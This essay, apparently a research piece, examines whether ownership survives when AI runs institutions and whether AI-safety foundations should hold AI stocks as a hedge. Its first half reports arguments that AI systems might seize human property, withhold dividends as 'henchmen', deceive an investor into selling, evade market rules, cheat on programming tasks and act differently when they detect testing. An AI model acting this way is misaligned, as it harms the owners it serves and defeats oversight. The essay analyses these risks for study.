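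That protection could weaken as the host country gets richer. Today other governments could respond to an American seizure by taking the trillions of dollars of shares that Americans own abroad. If American shares rose tenfold and foreign shares doubled, what Americans could lose would be five times smaller than today, relative to what the United States could seize. Trammell and Patel also warn that the country attracting the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined. By then it would no longer need foreigners' savings, and no other country would be strong enough to make it pay foreign investors.

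## Whether ownership is honoured when AI runs the institutions

All the claims compared so far depend on people who keep records, decide lawsuits and enforce rulings, and transformative AI could take over that work too. In that case, a retired nurse might own 1,000 shares in a shipping company that has just declared a dividend of $2 a share. AI systems manage the company, argue its lawsuits and guard its ports. The country's judges rely on AI to write their rulings, and its army consists mostly of drones.

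### Who would have a reason to pay

Human executives pay dividends partly because a board can fire them and because they usually own shares themselves. An AI manager has no salary to lose, but it might still pay a nurse her $2,000 dividend because its developers trained it to respect shareholders, or because the company hopes to sell more shares and wants investors to trust it. The second reason doesn't apply to a company that can fund its growth from profits.

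If the dividend doesn't arrive, the nurse can write to the company's lawyers. A human lawyer who helped hide it could lose their license. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents loyal to their principals but not to the law. A henchman obeys the law mainly to keep its principal out of trouble, so it would withhold the nurse's dividend whenever the company could get away with it.

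The nurse could then sue. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) reports that some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and that a Brazilian city used it to draft legislation in 2023. Kolt expects a few models to do most of this work, so the same mistake or bias could appear in the statute, the ruling and the appeal.

If the nurse wins in court, someone still has to make the company pay. Its guards won't desert, so the court needs the police or, in the extreme case, the army to enforce its ruling, and both answer to the government. The nurse can vote, but the government no longer needs her as a worker or soldier, and it barely needs her taxes.

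### Why titles might lapse

Rulers have protected property partly because they depended on other people to produce things and to fight. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and robots would end this dependence, because neither output nor military power would depend on a country's population. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to help, but that AI henchmen would not refuse. Rich people would lose this protection too, since they couldn't hire away an AI army that works without pay.

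Legal titles could also lose their force if the AI systems themselves ignore them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objected that Trammell and Patel's essay treated legal property rights as "inviolable laws of physics". In the full comment, included in Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, he compares a legal title to an ownership claim scrawled in crayon on an index card and waved at the sea.

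Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a longer version in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page that accompanies their book. They imagine a city of humans whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. They argue that nobody could predict when or how the humans would revolt, but that the humans would surely end up in charge.

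Mowshowitz points out that people could lose their economic position even if every property title were honoured. AI systems would find it hard to trade if they couldn't own anything, but if they can, they will probably invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital. The nurse would still receive her dividend, but it would be a shrinking share of output.

### AI that obeys the law

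O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially in government. If developers could build such agents reliably, the nurse might be safer than she is now, since the AI agents serving as the company's managers, its guards and the police would all insist that she be paid.

One commenter on *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, thinks something like this could grow out of current practice, because developers train models to follow published rulebooks and a chief executive who wanted to replace one secretly would need help from many employees. Other commenters reply that models still cheat on programming tasks, so they can't have absorbed their rulebooks very deeply. Kolt adds that AI agents often recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior, and that more capable ones might break the law in ways people can't detect. The constitution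 that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also didn't list obeying the law among its "hard constraints".

AI that obeyed the law perfectly would protect owners only as far as the law does. In 1952, American officials returned the steel mills they had seized because the Supreme Court ordered them to. Tax officials and bank clerks in Nazi Germany were also following the law when they took Jewish families' property through registers, special levies and decrees. A decree of November 1941 made Jews who lived abroad forfeit everything they owned, and officials applied it to people the government had deported. Law-following AI would therefore make owners depend heavily on whoever writes the law. A constitution that requires compensation for seized property would help, as long as it was hard to amend and the AI followed it too.

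### Whether AI systems would want stable property

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems with property of their own would have a selfish reason to respect human property. Forty-nine American states could amend the Constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterward. Similarly, an AI that helped to rob humans would have to worry that its own property would be taken next.

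Salib and Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would each do best by disabling the other first. If AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue, the two sides could make many small trades that neither would want to lose. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that AI systems would want protection from each other, and that only AI enforcers would be fast enough to provide it.

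Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI systems could respect each other's property and still take everything from humans, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief. They think this is particularly plausible if AI systems could inspect each other's minds instead of judging one another by past behavior. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI dominates, if AI systems coordinate almost perfectly, or if they settle on property rights for AI alone. But he expects AI to spread gradually through organizations that mix people and machines, which would make humans an awkward group to single out. He puts the chance of a runaway software explosion, which could produce a single dominant AI, at 5% to 10%. He made that estimate around the start of 2026, well before Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

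A simple calculation shows when the fear of being next would be enough. Suppose AI systems own a fraction a of all assets, which pay a constant income, and require a return i. Their wealth is then proportional to a/i. If they seize the rest, they own everything, but each now sees an extra yearly chance x of losing its own property, so their wealth is proportional to 1/(i + x). The seizure makes them richer only if:

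x < i × (1 − a)/a

With a required return of 5%, the results are:

| AI systems' share of all assets before the seizure | Increase in what they own | Extra yearly risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 900% | 45% |

A little mistrust would be enough to protect human owners if they held a tenth of the economy, but hardly anything would protect them if they held nine-tenths. The nurse's title is therefore safest if humans as a group own little, in which case most of them will have lost much of their current share of output.

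History supports both sides. Assadi argues that seizing property from everyone is ruinous, and cites War Communism, the period from 1918 to 1921 when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned grain. Production collapsed, partly because of the civil war, and Lenin soon allowed private trade again. But the old owners of the large factories never got them back.

The Cherokees are a clearer example of ownership not being honoured. They had treaties with the federal government and had taken up the farming it encouraged, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The government removed them anyway. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. But white settlers' titles remained secure and the economy kept growing, so Americans were able to take Cherokee land without seriously weakening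 their own property rights.

### Elites that outlived their armies

Past elites have sometimes kept their property for centuries after they could no longer defend it. English nobles lost their private armies under the Tudors, yet in the 1870s roughly 7,000 families still owned about four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. But they had also dominated Parliament for most of that time, and the nurse and her fellow shareholders might not have that kind of political power.

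Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. Independent India then promised the princes yearly payments in its constitution, but Parliament abolished the payments in 1971. Japan's samurai, whom Carvalho mentions as a precedent, fared worse. Once conscripts with rifles could defeat them, the government had little reason to keep paying their hereditary stipends. It replaced the stipends with bonds in 1876, and the price of rice roughly doubled over the next few years. In these cases, land lasted longer than a promise of payment from a state that no longer needed the recipients.

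These elites also faced other humans, who wanted titles and heirs of their own. Trammell and Ho describe how wealthy owners can sustain such an arrangement by each helping to punish anyone who breaks the rules. They warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset it.

### Losing property slowly

An owner might lose a holding without anyone openly refusing to honor it. Suppose malicious software controls everything the nurse sees on her phone. Her brokerage app falsely reports that the shipping company has collapsed, fake news stories explain why, and imitations of familiar commentators discuss it. When she calls the police, an AI answers. She sells her holding for almost nothing to whoever is behind the deception. The sale might even be legally valid. *On owning galaxies* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could get people to sign away all their property in a legally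 binding way.

Most losses would probably be less dramatic. A company could hire its largest investors and pay them salaries instead of dividends, or its controlling shareholders could buy out everyone else at a low price. Laws protect small shareholders from much of this today, but only if someone notices and sues. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules against market manipulation. The nurse could have her own AI check the accounts, but she would then have to trust that AI.

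Smarter traders are a lesser danger. Someone who holds an index fund for decades rarely trades, so other traders have few chances to outwit them. They also own the same class of shares as large institutions that can afford to watch the companies closely.

If fees, fraud and diverted profits take 3% of a holding each year, the owner has 40% of it left after 30 years. A 60% chance of losing everything at once would cause the same average loss. New laws can also erode holdings. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts that enclosed common land amounting to about a fifth of England. Many villagers lost their grazing rights, and some small farmers sold their new plots because they could not afford the fences and legal fees.

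Slow erosion would first reach holdings that few people watch. A sudden seizure would more likely start with whatever the new powers could use.

| Holding | Exposure to slow erosion | Exposure to sudden loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake in a private company | High, because few outsiders see the accounts | Depends on what the company owns |
| Index fund | Lower, because large institutions hold the same shares | High for the part in chips, data centers and power |
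| Bank deposit | High, through account fraud and fees | High if payment systems stop |
| House or farmland | Mostly through taxes and new rules | Low at first, unless the site is good for energy |
| Gold at home | Low, apart from scams | Low at first, because machines need little of it |

### Whether physical possession helps

Physical possession protects an owner much better against fraud than against force. Nobody can transfer a gold bar in its owner's safe by forging a message or altering a register. But a person can't defend a house against drones, and a government can order people to hand over their gold, as the US government did in 1933.

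One possible advantage of possessing machines is that their owner could threaten to switch them off. Trammell and Ho's kill switches would give citizens that power, though the essay warns of "immense risks" if someone built them badly into critical infrastructure. The threat would also work only as long as AI systems could neither disable the switch nor build other machines, so possessing a data center doesn't guarantee control of the AI running in it.

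A good record of ownership can matter more than possession. After 1990 Czechoslovakia returned many houses and fields that its communist government had taken four decades earlier. This was possible because the plots still existed and people could prove who had owned them.

### When the risk should change what people own

Let q be the chance that all titles fail together, d the chance that one particular kind of title fails even though the others survive, and s the share of output that the holding keeps if its title survives. Then:

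expected share = (1 − q) × (1 − d) × s

Suppose an index fund would keep 90% of its share and farmland 70%. If q is 40% and d is zero for both, the expected shares are 54% and 42%. The common risk lowers both by the same proportion, so the index fund's expected share is still higher. Such a risk is a reason to spend or give away more now, or to work on preventing the failure, but not to swap the index fund for farmland.

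The ranking changes if some titles outlast others. If the fund's title also has a 30% chance of failing on its own and the land's has a 5% chance, the expected shares become about 38% for the fund and 40% for the land. Fraud, asset freezes by foreign governments and seizures aimed at AI companies would all affect some titles more than others. The scenario Yudkowsky describes would not change the ranking, because every title would fail at once.

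The one exception is that a failure of all titles can change the ranking of assets if it is most likely in the futures where one asset does best. Suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely. With slow progress, AI shares end up with 50% of their initial portion of output and an index fund with 100%. With fast progress, the figures are 400% and 80%. If titles always hold, AI shares average 225% and the fund 90%. If titles never fail with slow progress but all fail in 90% of the fast futures, the averages are 45% and 54%. With these numbers, AI shares remain the better holding unless all titles fail in more than about 84% of the fast futures.

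## A foundation that buys AI stocks as a hedge

Most owners want to keep as large a share of output as they can, averaged over the futures they think likely. For a charitable foundation with a particular goal, a dollar may do more good in some futures than in others. If so, the foundation may do better with an asset that pays well in the futures where money does more good, even if it earns less on average. Roth Tran (2017) called this strategy mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*

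A charity that fights climate change could buy shares in oil companies as a hedge. If the world burns more oil than expected, the charity will need more money, and the shares should rise. If the world gives up oil, the shares fall, but the charity has less left to do. The researcher Hauke Hillebrandt illustrated this with a $1 million endowment and two equally likely futures, measuring the charity's results in years of healthy life.

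| | 1°C of warming | 4°C of warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Income from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Income from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Healthy years gained with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Healthy years gained with a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The oil shares earn 30% less on average, yet the charity does 11% more good with them.

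The result depends on money doing more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran's example is an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit. If that fraction is 1%, the campaign helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million, at the same cost. A charity that hands out a fixed number of nicotine patches would help the same number of people in both countries, so it would have much less reason to hedge.

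Roth Tran's model splits the effect of moving a dollar from asset k to asset j into three parts:

gain = E[U′] × E[r_j − r_k] + (β_j − β_k) × Cov(U′, r_m) + Cov(U′, ε_j − ε_k)

Here U′ is the good that one more dollar would do, r is an asset's return, r_m is the return of the whole market, β measures how strongly the asset moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return unrelated to the market. E is the average over possible futures, and Cov (covariance) is positive when two things tend to be high together. The first term is the ordinary preference for higher returns. The second matters to a foundation that needs more money when markets boom, or when they crash. The third is the hedge. A foundation may want more of the company-specific risk that ordinary investors diversify away, if the company does unexpectedly well when the foundation's money is most useful.

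Roth Tran recommends the strategy only for foundations with a specific goal. She says in *Mission insurance* (American Economic Association, 2019) that a university, whose purpose is education in general, could still be right to sell its oil shares.

### Fast AI and slow AI

A foundation that funds AI safety (research and policy work to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe) could hold AI stocks as a hedge. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI stocks return 2.2 times the original investment if progress is fast and 0.4 times if it is slow, while an index fund returns 1.5 and 1.1 times, respectively. Both average 1.3, so an investor who cared only about the average would have no preference.

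If money does three times as much good in the fast world, AI stocks score (3 × 2.2 + 0.4)/2 = 3.5 and the index fund scores 2.8. If money instead does three times as much good in the slow world, the index fund scores higher.

| | Return if AI is fast | Return if AI is slow | Score if money matters more in the fast world | Score if money matters more in the slow world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stocks | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
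| Index fund | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

These scores assume that a foundation's last dollar does as much good as its first. In practice it would fund the best projects first, so extra money would gradually do less. If a foundation puts a fraction x of its money in AI stocks and the rest in the index fund, it ends with 1.5 + 0.7x in the fast world and 1.1 − 0.7x in the slow one. Suppose the next dollar does half as much good whenever the budget doubles. The best mix makes the next dollar equally useful in both worlds:

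3/(1.5 + 0.7x) = 1/(1.1 − 0.7x)

This gives x = 0.64. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster declines. Its last column shows how much more useful money has to be in the fast world before the foundation should buy any AI stocks beyond those in the index.

| Value of the next dollar after the budget doubles | Best fraction in AI stocks | Required advantage of the fast world |
|---|---|---|
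| Unchanged | 100% | Any |
| Half | 64% | 1.36 times |
| A quarter | 21% | 1.86 times |

The required advantage rises because the foundation would be richer in the fast world even if it held only the index fund. It would already have paid for its best projects there, so extra money would do less good. Because of these diminishing returns, a small hedge is better than putting everything into AI.

### Whether safety money matters more when AI is fast

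Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the crucial one. Funding another draw now matters more if transformative AI is three years away than if it is 30 years away, because somebody else will probably draw the same idea within 30 years but might not within three.

But fast AI progress could also make the problem hopeless. If safety research needs ten years and AI arrives in two, an extra million dollars may change nothing, while in a slower world it might make the difference. A foundation that believed this should do the opposite of hedging, called mission leveraging, and hold assets that do well when AI progress falls short of investors' expectations.

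Even if money for AI safety does the most good when AI progresses quickly, the hedge works only if AI stocks rise in that case. They might not, for reasons that also worry ordinary shareholders.

| What happens | AI stocks | Need for safety money | Result of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, and listed companies keep the profits | Rise | High | Works |
| Fast progress, but rivals or customers get the gains | Flat or falling | High | Fails |
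| Fast progress, and governments take over the leading companies | May fall sharply | High | Fails |
| Progress stalls | Fall | Lower | Loses money that the foundation needs less |

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* makes a related argument about effective altruism (EA), whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Donations are probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, which is also when AI shares would probably crash. The essay also gives the counterargument that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI turned out to matter less than investors expected. That seems right for an ordinary crash, but it wouldn't help a foundation whose shares collapsed because of an AI disaster.

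A climate charity that buys oil stocks as a hedge has a similar difficulty. Oil companies can earn more when a cut in supply raises the price, even though the world then burns less oil.

### Dickens's model

In 2022 Dickens tried to estimate whether the hedge was worth its cost. His model has three assets. The first is a legacy asset, meaning whatever the donor already owns and cannot sell all at once, such as a founder's shares in one company. The second is a diversified portfolio with the best balance of risk and return for an ordinary investor, bought partly with borrowed money. The third is the hedge, a basket of AI stocks. Dickens asks which of the other two a donor should buy after selling a little of the legacy asset.

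The donor's aim is to make this number as high as possible:

U = −b/W

Here b is the level of AI progress, which stands for the size of the problem, and W is the donor's wealth. U is always negative. When the donor's wealth doubles, the remaining harm halves and an extra dollar does a quarter as much good, as in the last row of the earlier table. Doubling AI progress doubles the good that an extra dollar does.

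Dickens then needed two facts about AI progress. One was its volatility, or how far its growth in a typical year departs from the average. If progress were perfectly steady, there would be nothing to hedge. He estimated the volatility in three ways.

| Stand-in for AI progress | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|
| Revenue of a typical industry, 1973–2013 | 17.6% |
| Scores on AI benchmarks, 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
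| Forecasts of when general AI will arrive, from Metaculus | 4.3% to 8.9% |

The other was the correlation between AI progress and AI stocks, which would be 1 for a perfect hedge. Across industries, the correlation between revenue growth and stock returns was only 0.21, and fell to 0.04 after Dickens subtracted overall market movements. Chip stocks had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, while the S&P 500 had 0.15, so chip stocks were hardly a better hedge than an index fund. Dickens guessed that even a carefully chosen basket could not exceed about 0.5.

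These numbers come from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few listed companies depended mainly on AI then, so the correlation could well be higher now. It is still far from perfect, because shares also move for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

An earlier version of the model gives the best long-run size of a hedge:

fraction of wealth in the hedge = ρ × σ_b/(γ × σ_h)

Here ρ is the correlation, σ_b is the volatility of AI progress, σ_h is the volatility of the hedge, and γ is 2 for a donor with the aim above. The formula treats the hedge as a bet that AI stocks will beat the market, such as owning them while betting against an index fund. If volatility is 14% for AI progress and 18% for the hedge, the formula implies that the donor should put about 8% of their wealth in the hedge at a correlation of 0.2, and about 19% at 0.5. The same donor would borrow to put over 120% of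 their wealth in the diversified portfolio. Dickens concluded that donors should eventually have 5% to 20% of their portfolios in such hedges, after adjusting for risk.

But he also found that most donors would do better to buy a global portfolio of stocks and bonds first. To compare it fairly with AI stocks, he assumed the donor borrows enough to raise the volatility of either investment to 30%. The global portfolio has an expected return of 5% and volatility of 9%, so the donor would need to hold 3.3 times their own money in it. Its expected return would then be 16.7%, if borrowing is free. AI stocks, with an expected return of 7% and volatility of 25%, would require only 1.2 times the donor's money and return 8.4%. The hedge would have to do a great deal of good in the fast world to make up for an expected return about half as large.

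Hedging did worse than the leveraged diversified portfolio under most of the assumptions Dickens tried. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not add to their hedges.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

The result depends heavily on the cost of borrowing, which Dickens's framework sets to zero for simplicity. At an interest rate of 4%, with the same expected returns, the leveraged global portfolio would earn about 7.3% and the AI stocks 7.6%, so diversification would lose its advantage. This overstates the change, since other assets usually have to offer higher returns when interest rates are higher. But the leveraged portfolio borrows $2.30 for every dollar in the endowment, so its advantage is less secure when loans are expensive.

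Many foundations would refuse to borrow that much at any rate. Dickens estimates that a well-diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008. He agrees that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, because they can't turn a safe portfolio into one with high returns.

Hedging also does better if AI progress is more erratic than the benchmarks suggest, or if AI stocks follow that progress more closely. With fairly optimistic values for both, hedging beat the plain global portfolio. Even with optimistic values, it did worse than the kind of portfolio Dickens prefers, which favors cheap stocks and recent winners and which he expects to earn more.

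As Dickens says, the weakest part of the model is its formula for how much good money does. He also tried a version in which donors' money grows until transformative AI arrives, and the goal is to maximize the chance that somebody has solved the safety problem by then. In that version, hedging did worse than not hedging under every reasonable set of numbers. Another formula might favor hedging, but he didn't know of one.

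### What volatility costs

A stock that rises 50% one year and falls 50% the next ends at 75% of its original price, although its average yearly return was zero. More generally:

compound return ≈ average return − σ²/2

where σ is the volatility. Suppose the market has a compound return of 5% and volatility of 15%. Its average yearly return is then about 6.1%. AI stocks with the same average return and volatility of 30% have a compound return of only 1.6%. After 20 years, a dollar in the market would typically have grown to $2.65, and a dollar in AI stocks to $1.38.

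This objection is serious if a foundation puts its whole endowment into AI stocks, but weaker if the holding is small. If a foundation keeps a tenth of its money in AI stocks and the rest in the market, and the correlation between the two is 0.7, the extra volatility costs it about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The compound return also describes a typical outcome, while a hedge is meant for unusual ones. The two holdings in the example have the same average value across all possible futures, because a few enormous gains in AI stocks make up for many disappointing results. A foundation can accept the disappointing results if the enormous gains come in the futures where it needs the money. With a correlation of 0.2, many of those gains would come in other futures.

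### Money that arrives too late

AI stocks might soar only a few months before the danger arrives. A foundation can't train researchers, build an institute or persuade a legislature in that time, however rich it has become. In the two-world example without diminishing returns, AI stocks beat the index fund only if the foundation can spend at least a third of its fast-world money in time, because spending a smaller share would cancel its threefold advantage.

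Stock prices give some warning, since they rise when investors begin to expect profits, possibly years before the profits come. A foundation could decide in advance to sell some of its shares each time they double, and promise its grantees larger budgets when that happens. It could also spend more on computing power, or on AI systems that do research, which it can deploy faster than it can hire people. None of this helps a donor who holds shares in a private company and cannot find a buyer.

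### Owning what one opposes

An AI safety foundation that holds AI stocks becomes richer when the companies it worries about succeed. Its staff might then be slower to support a pause in AI development, or quicker to believe that a particular company is careful. Holding the shares in a foundation instead of a personal account removes the private gain, but people who give money away also like having more to give. Opponents could also say that the foundation's warnings about powerful AI were good for its portfolio.

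Roth Tran's model represents these drawbacks as the donations a foundation might lose and the discomfort of its managers. The loss of donations is often small, because 64% of American private foundations received none in 2011. The managers' discomfort depends on the people involved. For example, a family foundation whose founder lost a parent to lung cancer may refuse to own tobacco shares.

Avoiding AI stocks could be expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% to 50% of the stock market, an investor who excluded them would end up with 53% as much as one who owned the whole index (50/95). An index fund avoids most of that loss without a bet on AI in particular. Roth Tran also suggests buying related companies that don't cause the harm, such as a maker of medical devices for smokers' illnesses. A power company might be the equivalent for AI, though its shares would follow AI progress less closely.

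Whether the purchase helps the company depends on who sells the shares. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in its November offering gave the company money to spend on computing, while those who bought them on the Nasdaq the next day paid other investors.

Buying shares on an exchange can still help the company a little, because a higher share price means it gets more money when it next sells stock. Roth Tran found limited evidence that this matters. In a model by Heinkel and colleagues (2001), investors who shun polluters have to make up at least 20% of the market before a company cleans up. Studies of the boycott of companies in apartheid South Africa found mixed results. Petajisto (2009) found that joining the S&P 500 can raise a company's share price by up to 3%. Suppose index funds have to buy 10% of a company to produce such a rise, and that smaller purchases have proportionally smaller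 effects. A foundation that bought $100 million of Anthropic shares when the company was valued at $1.5 trillion would then raise the price by 0.002%. If Anthropic later held another sale as large as November's, it would receive about $2.4 million more. That would be a small harm for a foundation whose grants are meant to offset what the company does, but the hedge would need to do only a little good to outweigh it.

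### A hedge is not a bargain

Hedging is a reason to own AI stocks even if they are fairly priced or somewhat overpriced. A separate reason is that they may be underpriced. Many people who worry about AI also think that investors underestimate it. If they are right, a charity that buys malaria nets should want AI stocks just as much as one that funds AI safety.

If AI stocks in the two-world example were priced so high that they returned a fifth less in both worlds, they would return 1.04 times the stake on average, against 1.3 for the index fund. The two investments would then be equally useful to the foundation if money were three times as useful in the fast world and had no diminishing returns. Chen's households also accept a lower average return on AI shares to protect themselves against displacement. If enough households do this, a foundation should expect its own hedge to return less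 than the market on average.

The two motives also imply different times to sell. An investor who buys a stock because it is underpriced sells once other investors have noticed what the company is worth, while a hedger holds it until they need to spend the money.

In Dickens's model, whether a foundation should buy AI stocks depends most on whether it believes AI is underpriced. Under assumptions fairly hostile to hedging, AI stocks need to beat the stock market by only 1 percentage point a year to be a better purchase than the leveraged global portfolio. To be a better purchase than his preferred portfolio, they need to beat the market by 10 points, or by 3 points under friendlier assumptions. Donors who think they are hedging may therefore be relying mostly on a forecast of high returns.

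### Who already owns AI stocks

The OpenAI Foundation, the largest charity in the United States, is now almost entirely invested in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it had $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started that year with about $14 million. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

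The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience" (technical work to reduce AI's risks) among its first three programs, so its OpenAI stock is a hedge of sorts. It would be a poor hedge if another developer pulled ahead, because the danger would grow while OpenAI's shares fell. But the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and selling stock to diversify would reduce its stake in the company it is supposed to oversee.

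Anthropic's shareholders are the other large group. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January that came to about $21 billion, based on a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion each, reported by Fortune (2026). At the share price of early December, 80% of their Class A shares were worth about $160 billion. Many employees also plan to give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell, because many think the company is worth more than its price. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that in May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion of new charitable assets.

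Coefficient Giving, long one of the main funders of AI safety, got most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

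So much AI wealth among donors weakens the case for anyone else to hedge. Suppose other donors to the same cause have $9 for every dollar the foundation has, all of it in AI stocks, while the foundation holds the index fund. Together they end with 9 × 2.2 + 1.5 = 21.3 in the fast world and 9 × 0.4 + 1.1 = 4.7 in the slow one. Suppose also that the next dollar does half as much good each time the combined budget doubles, and that money is three times as useful in the fast world at any given budget. One more dollar is worth 3/21.3 = 0.14 in the fast world and 1/4.7 = 0.21 in the slow one. Since the foundation's money does about 50% more good when AI is slow, it should hold a smaller share of AI stocks than the index does, if it can.

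A crash would make that money especially valuable. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, points out that Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018, in 2020 and again in 2022. Safety organizations suddenly lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and grantees of its charitable fund had to worry about returning money they had already received. Transformer notes that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares don't carry that risk. But a charity that expected a gift next year could still be unable to pay its staff if the gift didn't come.

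The calculation assumes that all donors would fund the same work, but Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation seem unlikely to pay for a campaign to halt AI development or for lawsuits against their own companies. If AI advanced quickly, a foundation that wanted to fund such things could not count on their billions, and its opponents would be richer. It therefore has the strongest reason of any donor to hold AI stocks as a hedge, though it would probably also have the most trouble explaining them to its supporters.
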